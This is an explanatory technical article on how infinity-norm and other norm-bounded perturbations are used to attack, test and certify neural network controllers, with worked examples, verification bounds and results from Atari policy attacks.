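# Infinity-norm perturbations in the testing and verification of neural network controllers

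## Infinity-norm perturbations and why controllers are tested with them

A neural network controller is a neural network that reads measurements from a physical or simulated system and outputs a control action. For a motor-driven pendulum, the measurements are an angle and an angular velocity, and the action is a torque. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error, call the controller a policy. Nobody can tell by looking at a trained network's many numerical parameters how the action will change when a measurement is slightly wrong, so engineers have to test the network or prove properties of it. They usually consider errors in which every measurement may be off by at most a fixed amount ε, up or down, all at the same time. This limits the infinity norm of the error to ε, which is called the perturbation size.

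A controller that performs well on clean measurements can still fail when they are delayed or slightly wrong. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, trained networks to swing a pendulum up and hold it upright. An ordinary network scored −153, and a network with a built-in limit on its sensitivity scored −157. They then delayed the measurements by a tenth of a second and, in a separate test, added a small error chosen to do harm. In both tests, the network with limited sensitivity held the pendulum upright and the ordinary one did not. The ordinary network had learned to switch the direction of its torque abruptly at a boundary among its inputs, so a slightly wrong reading could reverse the torque.

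### Where a perturbation can enter the loop

Time runs in steps. At step t the system is in some state xₜ, the controller π computes an action uₜ = π(xₜ), and the system moves on to

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ)

where f stands for the physics and wₜ for a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The new state is the controller's next input, which closes the loop. A mistake at one step therefore comes back at the next, sometimes smaller and sometimes larger.

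An error can enter this loop at three places. In an observation perturbation, the controller sees xₜ + vₜ, but the system still evolves from the true state xₜ. The disturbance wₜ may change the true state itself. The starting state x₀ may also lie anywhere in some range, because a pendulum's release angle varies between runs. Robustness to one of these errors implies little about robustness to the others. For example, a controller that outputs the same torque whatever it reads is perfectly robust to observation perturbations but cannot correct for disturbances such as wind.

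Researchers differ in which of these entrances they open. Barbara and colleagues perturb the observation. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, use a linear model in which one signal w reaches both the state x and the measurement y. In lightly simplified notation:

x[t+1] = A x[t] + B u[t] + E w[t]

y[t] = C x[t] + F w[t]

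The matrices E and F set how much of w goes to each. A separate block accounts for errors in the model itself, such as a wrong physical parameter. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) start one example from a range of initial states and compute bounds on the system's state one step later.

It also matters whether a result concerns the network alone or the whole loop. An open-loop property describes the network's output for a single input, for example that the torque for this reading stays positive under every allowed error. A closed-loop property describes the system over time, for example that the pendulum stays up. To attack a closed-loop property, an attacker looks for the whole sequence of errors v₀, v₁, … that lowers the total reward the most, and needs gradients through the physics to do so efficiently. Barbara and colleagues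 describe the common shortcut for when the physics is unknown or not differentiable, which is to look at each step for the error that changes the action most. The shortcut takes little computation, but it can mislead in both directions, because one large change of torque may do no harm while a series of small, well-timed changes may topple the pendulum.

### Norms, balls and boxes

A norm boils a list of changes down to one number. For a perturbation v = (v₁, …, vₙ), the three in common use are

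‖v‖₁ = |v₁| + … + |vₙ|

‖v‖₂ = √(v₁² + … + vₙ²)

‖v‖∞ = the largest of |v₁|, …, |vₙ|

The 2-norm is ordinary Euclidean distance. If four sensors are each off by 0.1, the error has a 1-norm of 0.4, a 2-norm of 0.2 and an infinity-norm of 0.1. If only one of the four is off by 0.1, all three norms are 0.1.

The inputs that can be reached from the original input x by a perturbation of norm at most ε form a ball around x. In two dimensions, the 1-norm ball is a diamond, the 2-norm ball a disc and the infinity-norm ball a square. In any number of dimensions, the infinity-norm ball contains every input whose i-th coordinate lies between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε for all i. It is therefore a box, a set in which each coordinate has its own lower and upper limit, with the same half-width ε in every coordinate.

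The corners of the box, where every coordinate is at its limit, lie at Euclidean distance ε√n from the centre, so they get further away as the number of inputs n grows. The distance is 2ε for four inputs and 100ε for a camera image with 10,000 pixels.

### A linear controller with four inputs

A controller simple enough to work out by hand already shows most of what matters about the choice of norm. Take

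u = 3x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄

and suppose the current reading is x = (0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3), so that u = 0.4. An attacker wants to push u down as far as possible with a perturbation of size 0.1.

Under the infinity norm, the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.1 independently, so it moves each one the full 0.1 in the direction that lowers u. This lowers u by 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. Under the 2-norm, the attacker does best by moving directly against the weight vector, which lowers u by 0.1 times that vector's Euclidean length, 0.1 × √10.5 ≈ 0.32. Under the 1-norm, the absolute changes can sum to at most 0.1, so the attacker puts the whole change on the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, which lowers u by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

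| Norm | Worst perturbation of size 0.1 | Change in u | Smallest size at which u stops being positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | −0.5 | 0.080 |
| 2 | (−0.093, 0.031, −0.015, −0.015) | −0.324 | 0.123 |
| 1 | (−0.1, 0, 0, 0) | −0.3 | 0.133 |

The last column gives the critical size, which is the smallest ε at which some allowed perturbation breaks the stated property, here "u is positive". For this linear controller, it is the starting value of u, 0.4, divided by 5, 3.24 or 3, depending on the norm. All three sizes describe the same controller at the same reading, so a critical size means very little if the norm isn't given.

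The ranking of the three norms also depends on how their limits are set. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, compared the norms with larger limits for the 2-norm (ε√n) and the 1-norm (εn), so that each ball just reaches the corners of the infinity-norm box. In this example, those limits are 0.2 and 0.4, and the worst changes become 0.648 and 1.2, against 0.5 for the infinity norm. For the same controller, the infinity norm is therefore the harshest of the three tests at equal ε and the mildest with the enlarged limits.

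### Reasons for choosing the infinity norm

The most practical reason to test controllers with infinity-norm perturbations is that instrument makers specify errors separately for each channel. The standard international guide to measurement uncertainty (JCGM, 2008) gives the example of a digital voltmeter. The manufacturer specifies accuracy to within 14 millionths of the reading plus 2 millionths of the range, which for a reading of about 0.93 volts on the 1-volt range comes to plus or minus 15 microvolts. Several such specifications together define a box of possible errors. Rounding also produces a box, because a converter that rounds to the nearest multiple of q makes an error of at most q/2 on each channel, regardless of the values on the other channels.

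Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument for images in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. They reasoned that a classifier should not respond differently to a perturbed input if every entry of the perturbation is smaller than the input's precision, and so the natural limit applies to the largest entry.

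People sometimes rely too heavily on the argument from tolerances. The voltmeter's half-width depends on the reading, and a gyroscope's is unrelated to a joint encoder's, so specifications lead to a box with unequal sides. Using a single ε for every input is an extra assumption, and it matters a good deal for walking robots. In its measurement guide, JCGM also assumes that the error is equally likely to lie anywhere between the limits, converts the 15 microvolts into a standard uncertainty of 8.7, and combines that statistically with other sources of error. A robustness tester keeps the limits but ignores the probabilities, so the corner of the box where every sensor errs by the maximum in the most harmful direction counts as much as the centre. That is reasonable where an attacker might cause this combination of errors or it might occur over a long operating life, but no data sheet lists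 it as likely.

The remaining reasons have to do with computation. Li and colleagues give the formula that their verifier relies on. For a linear function a·x + b over a box with lower limits l and upper limits h, the minimum is

(positive part of a)·l + (negative part of a)·h + b

The output is lowest when each input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and each input with a negative weight is at its upper limit. In the four-input example, the limits are l = (0.1, 0.3, 0, 0.2) and h = (0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4). The formula gives 0.3 − 0.5 + 0 + 0.1 = −0.1, the same as 0.4 − 0.5.

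The other two norms also have closed forms, as the example showed, but a box has the further advantage that its coordinates vary independently. A neural network alternates linear layers with simple functions that act on one number at a time, and such a function turns an interval into an interval. A program can therefore carry a box through the network layer by layer, which is the starting point for bound propagation. If the program cannot reach an answer on the whole box, it can cut the box into two smaller boxes and try again on each, whereas half a Euclidean ball is not a ball. A box can also be described completely by 2n linear inequalities, the form that linear and mixed-integer solvers take as input, while a Euclidean ball requires a quadratic constraint.

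None of this shows that real errors fill a box. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) adopts a small infinity norm as the field's common formulation of "similar" inputs but acknowledges that similarity is very hard to define, giving the example of an image and a crop of it. Sensor delay raises a similar problem for controllers. If a pendulum turns at 5 radians per second, a delay of a tenth of a second puts the angle reading off by half a radian, but the same delay causes no error when the pendulum hangs still, so no fixed ε describes the error well.

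### Peak bounds in control theory

Control engineers had worked with errors known only by their bounds for decades before the first adversarial attacks on neural networks. In *Recursive state estimation*, Schweppe (1968) estimated the state of a linear system when the inputs and observation errors are unknown except for a bound on their magnitude or energy. The result is a set of possible states, whereas a statistical method would give a best estimate with a spread around it. The phrase "unknown but bounded", from Schweppe's subtitle, became the name of the approach.

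Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), who credited Hans Witsenhausen with taking this approach first, allowed uncertainty in the same three places: the initial state, the dynamics and the measurement. They considered two kinds of limit. An energy limit caps a weighted sum of squares over the whole period, so an error that has been large early on must be small later. An instantaneous limit caps the error at each moment, regardless of earlier errors. Under an energy limit, the set of possible states is an ellipsoid whose centre obeys the equations of the Kalman filter, the standard statistical estimator. Under an instantaneous limit, the set is generally hard to describe with finitely many numbers, so they used an ellipsoid that contains it. They still called this the "more practically important" case. In related work they connected this kind of estimation with reachability, the question of which states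 a system can get to, and much closed-loop verification of neural controllers is still a version of that question.

A steady wind shows why limiting a disturbance's peak is useful, even though a peak limit is harder to work with than an energy limit. Suppose the wind pushes with strength 0.1 at every step. Its energy grows by 0.01 per step without end, so any energy limit eventually rules out this ordinary wind, while its peak stays at 0.1. Control theorists call such a disturbance persistent: it may act at every time step, with a limit on its size at each step but not on its total.

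Vidyasagar (1986), in *Optimal rejection of persistent bounded disturbances*, posed the matching design problem, which is to choose the controller that makes the largest output as small as possible when such a disturbance does its worst. Dahleh and Pearson (1987), in *l¹-optimal feedback controllers for MIMO discrete-time systems*, solved a version for systems with several inputs and outputs, and got the optimal value from a linear program. The l¹ in the title is the sum of absolute values again, this time taken over time. Consider a system with a single state,

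x[t+1] = 0.9 x[t] + w[t], with |w[t]| at most 0.1

The state is a weighted sum of past disturbances, with weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. This is a linear function over a box, as in the four-input example, so the worst case is again 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights. The weights add up to 10, so a system that starts at zero never exceeds 1, however long the disturbance lasts. Wang and colleagues use the same quantity, extended to several channels, for the linear part of their loop.

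The H∞ norm of a system is different from the infinity norm of a signal, despite the similar names. Pearson and Boyd (1987) explain in *Design of l1 Optimal Controllers* that a system's l1 norm determines its peak gain, while its H∞ norm determines its root-mean-square gain. An H∞ guarantee therefore concerns energy, and a reader who wants to know about peak errors needs the l1 norm. "Peak" refers to time and doesn't specify how the channels are combined. Bertsekas and Rhodes, for example, used an ellipsoidal limit at each moment, which is closer to a 2-norm across the channels. The infinity norm of a whole signal takes the maximum over both time and channels.

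Testers of neural controllers took their ε mostly from image classification rather than from this tradition. Huang and colleagues applied an image attack to game-playing policies. Image researchers had based the bound on the precision of pixels, whereas control researchers had reached the same bound by considering disturbances, such as wind, that can continue indefinitely. It was not until 2019 that Wang and colleagues combined tools from both fields to certify a neural controller in a feedback loop.

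### From the linear example to gradient attacks

A real controller is not linear, but a smooth function looks linear up close. Let J(x) be a loss that measures damage; in the pendulum's case it could be the size of the change in torque. Near the current reading,

J(x + v) ≈ J(x) + g·v

where g is the gradient of J with respect to the input. This is the four-input example with g in place of the weights, and it has the same solution: move every coordinate by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign,

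v = ε · sign(g)

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one gradient, which takes about as much computation as a training step on one example. For a linear model, it finds the exact worst-case perturbation. They tested it on a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

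Random sensor noise of the same size is a far weaker test of a controller, even over a thousand runs. If a linear function has n weights of average magnitude m, the signed perturbation shifts the output by εmn, while independent random errors mostly cancel and their combined effect grows only with √n. For 10,000 equal weights and uniformly distributed errors, the signed perturbation shifts the output about 170 times as far as a typical random one. Random noise is also less effective in training. A network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM perturbations misclassified 17.9% of the inputs that FGSM produced against it, while networks trained on random noise of the same size misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise.

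The case against random testing is weaker when the controller has very few inputs. In the four-input example, the box has sixteen corners, so picking corners at random will soon hit the worst one. But the case is stronger again in a closed-loop test, where four sensors over 200 time steps give the attacker 800 values to choose.

FGSM trusts the linear approximation over the whole box, and for a network with sharp bends that is asking a lot. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes smaller steps and looks again after each. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the attack repeats

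new x = clip( x + α · sign(gradient of J at x) )

where α is the step size and "clip" returns any coordinate that has left the box to the nearest limit. (For a box, clipping is all the projection there is, which is one more convenience of the infinity norm.) Mądry and colleagues also restart the attack from random points inside the box. For some losses a random start is a necessity. If J is the squared change in the action, it is at its minimum at the original reading, the gradient there is zero, and an attack that starts at that point goes nowhere.

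Even with small steps, PGD can miss. Consider a controller with one input,

u = 0.5 + x − 15 · max(0, x − 0.05)

at the reading x = 0, with ε = 0.1 and an attacker who wants u to stop being positive. At x = 0 the slope is +1, so lowering u means lowering x. FGSM jumps to −0.1 and finds u = 0.4. PGD from the same start walks to −0.1, finds 0.4 as well, and stays there. Yet at x = +0.1 the output is −0.15, and the property fails. Only a run that starts above 0.05, in the top quarter of the interval, sees the steep downward slope and follows it. With one input, a handful of restarts will do. If the bend appeared only when ten inputs all sat in their own top quarters, about one random start in a million would land in the right place.

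To check whether PGD misses much worse perturbations, Mądry and colleagues ran it on five images from each of two standard datasets, using 100,000 random starting points per image. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better than PGD, but granted that isolated, much worse points might exist where such methods cannot easily reach them. Their evidence comes from image classifiers, and how far it extends to a controller with a few inputs and steep switching boundaries has to be tested.

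### Bounding the critical size from both sides

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* states the attacker's problem as finding the smallest ‖v‖∞ that changes the network's decision, and the defender's as proving that this smallest value exceeds a chosen ε. That value is the critical size. A successful attack at size 0.09 shows that the critical size is at most 0.09. A certificate, meaning a proof that the property holds for every perturbation in a given set, shows that the critical size is above any ε it covers. Programs that produce certificates are called verifiers, and a verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes attacks as best-effort methods that find upper bounds but cannot show that those bounds are tight.

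A failed attack gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the critical size, because the controller may be robust or the search may be poor, and the failure alone doesn't show which. In the one-input example, PGD from the centre of the interval fails at ε = 0.1, although the true critical size is 1.25/14, about 0.089. If a paper reports only that "the attack did not succeed up to ε", its estimate of robustness is optimistic by an unknown amount.

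When a verifier works by approximation, its failure to prove a property doesn't show that the property is false. For example, we can try to certify the one-input controller by hand by bounding the two terms that contain x separately. For ε above 0.05, the linear term is at least −ε and the term with the bend subtracts at most 15(ε − 0.05), so u is at least 1.25 − 16ε, which is positive up to ε = 0.078. This bound is sound but loose, because it uses x = −ε in one term and x = ε in the other. Between 0.078 and 0.089, u is still always positive, but this method cannot prove it.

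A complete verifier, one that always finds either a proof or a counterexample given enough time, would close that gap. But for networks built from the common ReLU unit, max(0, z), the problem is NP-complete, as *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) notes, so the worst-case running time of every known method grows very rapidly with the size of the network. The paper's approximate method produced certified bounds within a factor of two to three of the exact answer on small networks, in less than a ten-thousandth of the time. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still divides verifiers into those that approximate the bounds and those that use more computation to achieve completeness.

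The gap between the two bounds is also useful to measure. Infinity-norm balls nest inside one another, so a property certified at one ε holds at every smaller one, and a binary search can find the largest ε that a verifier certifies and the smallest at which an attack succeeds. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) did this for ten handwritten digits. For networks trained normally or against attacks, the certified ε was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the ε at which PGD succeeded. The gap hardly narrowed with the best verifier of the family under study, which led to the "barrier" of the title. Part of such a gap may come from the attack missing smaller perturbations that would succeed, but this can't be determined from the two bounds alone.

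The critical size is specific to one input and one property. Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, therefore use complete verifiers to measure it for each input and study the whole distribution. They report that the amount of computation required limited the precision they could reach on some of the larger image networks. For a controller, the critical size also varies along a trajectory. It is much smaller when the pendulum is near the top and the torque is about to switch sign than when the pendulum hangs at rest. A single figure for the controller must therefore be a minimum, an average or the value at a chosen moment.

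### Carrying results from one norm to another

For any perturbation of n inputs,

‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ ‖v‖₁

‖v‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖v‖∞ and ‖v‖₁ ≤ n · ‖v‖∞

The first line becomes an equality when only one entry is nonzero, and the second when all entries have the same magnitude. These inequalities determine which balls lie inside others. A certificate for one set also holds for any subset, because it covers every point there, but it may not hold for a larger set. A successful attack found in one set also works for any set that contains it, because the larger set includes the same perturbation, but a smaller set may not.

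| Known result, n inputs | What follows in the infinity norm |
|---|---|
| Certificate for 2-norm radius r | Certificate for size r/√n |
| Certificate for 1-norm radius r | Certificate for size r/n |
| Successful attack with 2-norm or 1-norm r | Successful attack at size r, often smaller |

An infinity-norm certificate of size s also covers the 2-norm and 1-norm balls of radius s, because the infinity-norm box of that size contains both. However, a successful infinity-norm attack of size s only guarantees that some attack succeeds within the 2-norm ball of radius s√n, where n is the input dimension.

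Most misreadings start with the factor of √n between the two norms. With 10,000 inputs, a 2-norm certificate of radius 0.5 guarantees only 0.005 per input if all inputs can change at once, half as much as an infinity-norm certificate of radius 0.01. Barbara and colleagues, whose controllers have a limit on their sensitivity in the 2-norm, similarly note that the 2-norm is only a loose upper bound on the infinity norm in high dimensions. The loss is smaller on a typical laboratory system with a handful of sensors, such as a factor of two for four inputs.

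The conversion is safe but often pessimistic. The four-input controller keeps u positive for every perturbation with a 2-norm below 0.123. Dividing by √4 gives an infinity-norm guarantee of about 0.062, while the true critical size is 0.08. The two values would be equal if the four weights had the same magnitude, so r/√n is the best guarantee possible without knowing more about the controller.

An attack that stays within a 2-norm bound also stays within an infinity-norm bound of the same size, because no entry of a vector can be larger in magnitude than the vector's 2-norm. The harmful error in the pendulum experiment had a 2-norm of at most 0.11 at every step, so the ordinary network would also fail an infinity-norm test of that size, and there is no need to run the test to know this.

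The rule compares sets of perturbations, so everything else has to stay the same, including the units. If one team divides each sensor value by its typical spread before applying ε and another works in radians, their boxes have different shapes and neither necessarily contains the other. The rule applies across time steps as well. An error at a single step is a persistent disturbance that is zero at every other step, so a closed-loop certificate against persistent disturbances covers the single error, and an attack that succeeds with one error counts as a persistent attack. The property being proved must also stay the same. An inequality between norms can't turn a proof that the torque stays positive for one reading into a proof that the pendulum stays up.

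## Atari game policies attacked under three norms

Researchers began attacking trained policies in this way in 2017. Huang and colleagues trained networks to play four Atari 2600 games from the screen image: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. During play, they perturbed the networks' observations by slightly altering each image before it reached the network.

The network's input is a stack of the last four screens in greyscale, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness values between 0 and 1. The input therefore has d = 28,224 numbers, compared with two for the pendulum. The output is a choice among joystick actions. Huang and colleagues trained the networks with three algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the future score that each action would lead to, called its Q-value, and takes the action with the highest Q-value. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and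 asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) both learn a probability for each action. TRPO limits how far one update may change the policy, while A3C combines updates from many copies of the game running in parallel. For each game and algorithm, the researchers trained five networks from different random starting weights and kept up to three of the best. Every reported score is an average over ten runs.

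### Applying FGSM without a correct label

The fast gradient sign method needs a loss to increase. For a classifier this is the error against the correct label, but nobody has labelled the correct joystick move for every frame of Pong. Huang and colleagues assumed that a trained policy plays well and treated its own favourite action a* as the correct one. The loss is then

J = −log p(a*)

where p(a*) is the probability the network gives to that action. Raising J makes the policy less likely to do what it would have done.

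This doesn't work directly for a DQN, which has no probabilities. It always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and a tiny change to the image almost never changes which one that is, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The researchers therefore turned the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax:

p(a) = exp(Q(a)) / (sum of exp(Q(b)) over all actions b)

Suppose the Q-values for up, stay and down are 2.0, 1.9 and 1.0. The softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16, which change smoothly with the pixels, so the attacker can compute which pixels bring "stay" closer to overtaking "up". The attacker uses the softmax only to compute the perturbation, and during play the DQN still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

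The loss doesn't reflect how bad the replacement action is. Replacing "up" with "stay" may be harmless in one frame and lose the point in another, and the attack has no lookahead to distinguish the two cases. Huang and colleagues chose a single-step attack because it takes little computation, accepting that it would sometimes fail where a slower attack would succeed, so their results understate what a slower attack could do.

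### Scores under attack

With ε = 0.001, the infinity-norm attack cut the score by half or more in many combinations of game and algorithm. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of the step between brightness levels in an 8-bit image, so rounding to 8 bits removes it. The policies should not have responded to such a small change, according to Goodfellow and colleagues' precision argument.

A perturbation this small can exist only in the floating-point numbers that go into the network, so someone who tampers with the camera or with stored 8-bit frames couldn't deliver it. The formula also perturbs the whole stack of four screens separately at each step, so the same screen can carry a different perturbation each time the network sees it. This too requires access to the software. The result is strong evidence that the policies are fragile, but weaker evidence that an outsider could exploit this.

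The attacks degraded policies trained with DQN more than the others, especially under the infinity norm in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. These comparisons used few networks each, and only one for Seaquest with A3C.

Huang and colleagues also tested attackers who couldn't see inside the target network. The attacker trains a separate policy on the same game, computes a perturbation for that policy, and applies it to the target. The attack was less effective when the two policies started from different random weights, and weaker still when they were trained with different algorithms, but it still lowered the score considerably in most games. For most games and algorithms, however, perturbations limited in the 1-norm transferred between algorithms with hardly any loss of effect. One published example suggests why. In Pong, the best 1-norm perturbation painted a fake ball below the real one.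 Any policy that has learned to play Pong follows the ball, whereas a faint pattern over the whole screen has to fit the weights of a particular network.

### Why the 1-norm attack came out strongest

The 1-norm attacks did the most damage at every ε. But Huang and colleagues gave the 2-norm and 1-norm attacks larger budgets, ε√d and εd, which are 0.168 and 28.2 when ε = 0.001.

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so the 1-norm attacker changes the pixel with the largest gradient as much as that range allows, then the pixel with the next largest, until it has used its budget. A budget of 28.2 is enough to turn about 28 pixel values, or one in a thousand, from black to white.

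The infinity-norm attacker changes all 28,224 values by 0.001. With these budgets, the infinity-norm box lies inside both of the other balls, so the 1-norm attacker can make any perturbation the infinity-norm attacker can, and many others.

For the linearised loss, as for the four-input controller, these budgets make the 1-norm the harshest test and the infinity norm the mildest. The 1-norm attacker's advantage over the infinity-norm attacker depends on how unequal the gradient entries are. With the pixel limits, the infinity-norm attacker raises the loss by a thousandth of every gradient entry, or about 28 times the average entry in total. The 1-norm attacker raises it by the sum of about the 28 largest entries. The advantage is therefore roughly the ratio of the average among those 28 entries to the average over all entries. That ratio is probably large in Pong, where most of the screen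 is empty background.

The ranking is therefore partly, but not entirely, a product of the budgets. The containment guarantees only that a 1-norm perturbation at least as harmful exists, and a one-step attack could easily miss it. Turning a pixel from black to white is a large change, and the linear approximation might have been badly wrong over it. The experiments show that the approximation was accurate enough for a crude attack to find the few pixels that matter. They don't show that policies would still be more vulnerable to sparse changes than to faint ones under different budgets.

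Comparisons between training algorithms are free of this problem, since they hold the norm and ε fixed.

### Other ways to match budgets

The same scaling had already caused an argument about image classifiers. In a talk, Goodfellow compared a 2-norm ball of radius 3.96 around a handwritten 3 with an infinity-norm box of half-width 3.96/√d, about 0.14. The ball contained a natural-looking 7 and the box excluded such changes of class, which seemed to favour the infinity norm as a definition of a harmless change. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) calls this comparison unfair to the 2-norm, because the box fits inside the ball and its share of the ball's volume approaches zero as d grows.

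It proposes instead to give the 2-norm set the same volume as the infinity-norm set. In high dimensions, this multiplies the 2-norm budget ε√d by √(2/(eπ)), about 0.48. The same calculation for the 1-norm gives a budget of εd/e. For the Atari input, the 2-norm budget becomes 0.081 and the 1-norm budget becomes 10.4, and none of the three sets contains another.

A made-up gradient shows how much the rule matters. Suppose the gradient entries have magnitude 1 for 100 of the 28,224 pixel values, those around the ball and the paddle, and 0.01 for all the others. Suppose also that those 100 values can move the full range. The infinity-norm attacker with ε = 0.001 can then raise the linearised loss by 0.38.

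| Matching rule | 2-norm budget | Increase in loss | 1-norm budget | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number in every norm | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Equal volume | 0.081 | 0.82 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Budgets of Huang and colleagues | 0.168 | 1.70 | 28.2 | 28.2 |

Equal volume gives the same ranking as the budgets of Huang and colleagues, and using the same number in every norm reverses it.

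Matching perturbation sets by volume can mislead, because volume describes where random points fall and attackers don't choose perturbations at random. *Provable robustness against all adversarial lₚ-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) compared a 1-norm ball with an infinity-norm box on image classifiers. Most of the ball's volume lay inside the box, but none of the successful 1-norm perturbations did, and none of the successful infinity-norm perturbations lay inside the ball.

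Image researchers mostly rely on convention instead. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the usual budgets as 8/255 in the infinity norm, 0.5 in the 2-norm and 12 in the 1-norm. These are chosen so that the set of perturbations allowed under one norm never contains the set allowed under another. For the 1-norm set to contain the infinity-norm set, its budget would have to be 96.4, about eight times as large. A network trained against infinity-norm attacks kept 48.1% accuracy under those attacks and 59.8% under 2-norm attacks, but only 7.7% under 1-norm attacks. Three further passes through the training data, with 1-norm attacks added, raised accuracy under 1-norm attacks to 48.7% and lowered it under infinity-norm attacks to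 44.3%. Since the 1-norm set doesn't contain the infinity-norm set at these budgets, the 7.7% can't be explained by the 1-norm attacker having all the infinity-norm attacker's options and more.

Another way to set the perturbation budget is to compare it with random noise. For Atari policies, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) sets the 2-norm budget at a level where Gaussian noise of the same norm hardly affects the score, so any large drop must come from the direction of the perturbation. The same method could set a budget for each norm separately, but this would make policies harder to compare, because a policy that tolerates more noise would face a stronger attacker.

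Rules of this kind don't determine how large ε should be. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) complain that researchers often choose ε empirically, and that a value suited to one task or training algorithm may not suit another.

Huang and colleagues wrote that an attacker may sometimes want to change every input by a tiny amount, and at other times to change only a few inputs. They suggested the infinity norm for attacks that have to stay invisible, and thought the 1-norm might be better where visibility doesn't matter. They didn't present their scaling as a fair comparison of the norms, and the attacker's aim is a sounder basis for choosing a norm than any ranking by damage. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) similarly recommends that, for classifiers, the notion of closeness should fit the perturbation one wants to guard against. A few stuck pixels or a speck on the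 lens, for example, suggest a 1-norm budget.

### Image attacks without a norm bound

Many changes that a camera could plausibly produce fit none of the three norms well. If the white ball in Pong moves one pixel to the side against a black background, some pixels go from black to white and others from white to black, so the infinity norm of the change is 1, the largest possible. An infinity-norm bound of ε = 0.06 excludes this change but allows visible speckle over the entire screen.

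Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested simple image changes on five Atari games, including small rotations, shifts of a pixel or two, blurring, and changes of brightness and contrast. All were chosen without knowledge of the policy's weights. Korkmaz compared them with an optimised attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the action, and measured how different the images look with LPIPS, a distance computed from the internal activations of an image-recognition network. In Pong, rotating the screen by 3 degrees removed 99% of the achievable score at a perceptual distance of 0.10, while the optimised attack did the same damage at 0.61. The simple changes weren't always less visible, though. In BankHeist, blurring was about as damaging as the optimised attack but had two and a half times its perceptual distance.

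Korkmaz also tested policies trained to resist norm-bounded perturbations and concluded that they are less robust than ordinary ones, but the evidence is more mixed. Over a range of brightness changes, an ordinary policy was almost unaffected, while the performance of one trained for robustness collapsed. Shifts of one or two pixels severely degraded the play of both kinds. But in BankHeist, blurring reduced the score of one robustly trained policy by only 0.3%, compared with 98% for the ordinary policy. Training against one set of perturbations seems to have unpredictable effects on robustness to others.

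More recent attacks use generative models to draw a false scene. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, train a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step, to generate the next frame of a game from the preceding frames and actions. During an attack, they nudge each step towards a frame that would make the policy choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state. A second network, trained on clean frames, steers the result towards realistic frames. One version of the attack, SHIFT-O, starts from the true history and alters details, for example by adding a car or removing a pedestrian. The other, SHIFT-I, continues from the false frames already shown to the policy, so that the policy sees a consistent but imaginary game.

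The SHIFT attacks were developed because new defences had made older attacks nearly harmless. Both the SHIFT attacks and these defences use diffusion models, which the defences use to reconstruct the true frame from a perturbed one. In Pong, PGD with an infinity-norm limit of 1/255 reduced an undefended policy's score from a perfect 21 to −21, the worst possible. With a denoising defence, the policy scored 20.8 under the same attack but −20.0 under SHIFT-I.

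The results for Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, also show how visible the attacks are. The policy in this table has a denoising defence. An ordinary policy scores 34.1 when it is not attacked.

| Attack on Freeway | Score | Steps where the action changed | Perceptual distance (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 0.002 |
| PGD, ε = 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 0.167 |
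| Rotation by 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% | 0.035 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 0.001 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 0.018 |

Raising ε fifteenfold, to 15/255, improved the PGD attack by one point and made the perturbation obvious. Two automatic detectors that look for unusual jumps between frames caught PGD at this ε but missed both versions of SHIFT. Sun and colleagues explain that noise like PGD's does not move any of the cars, so a denoiser can recover the scene.

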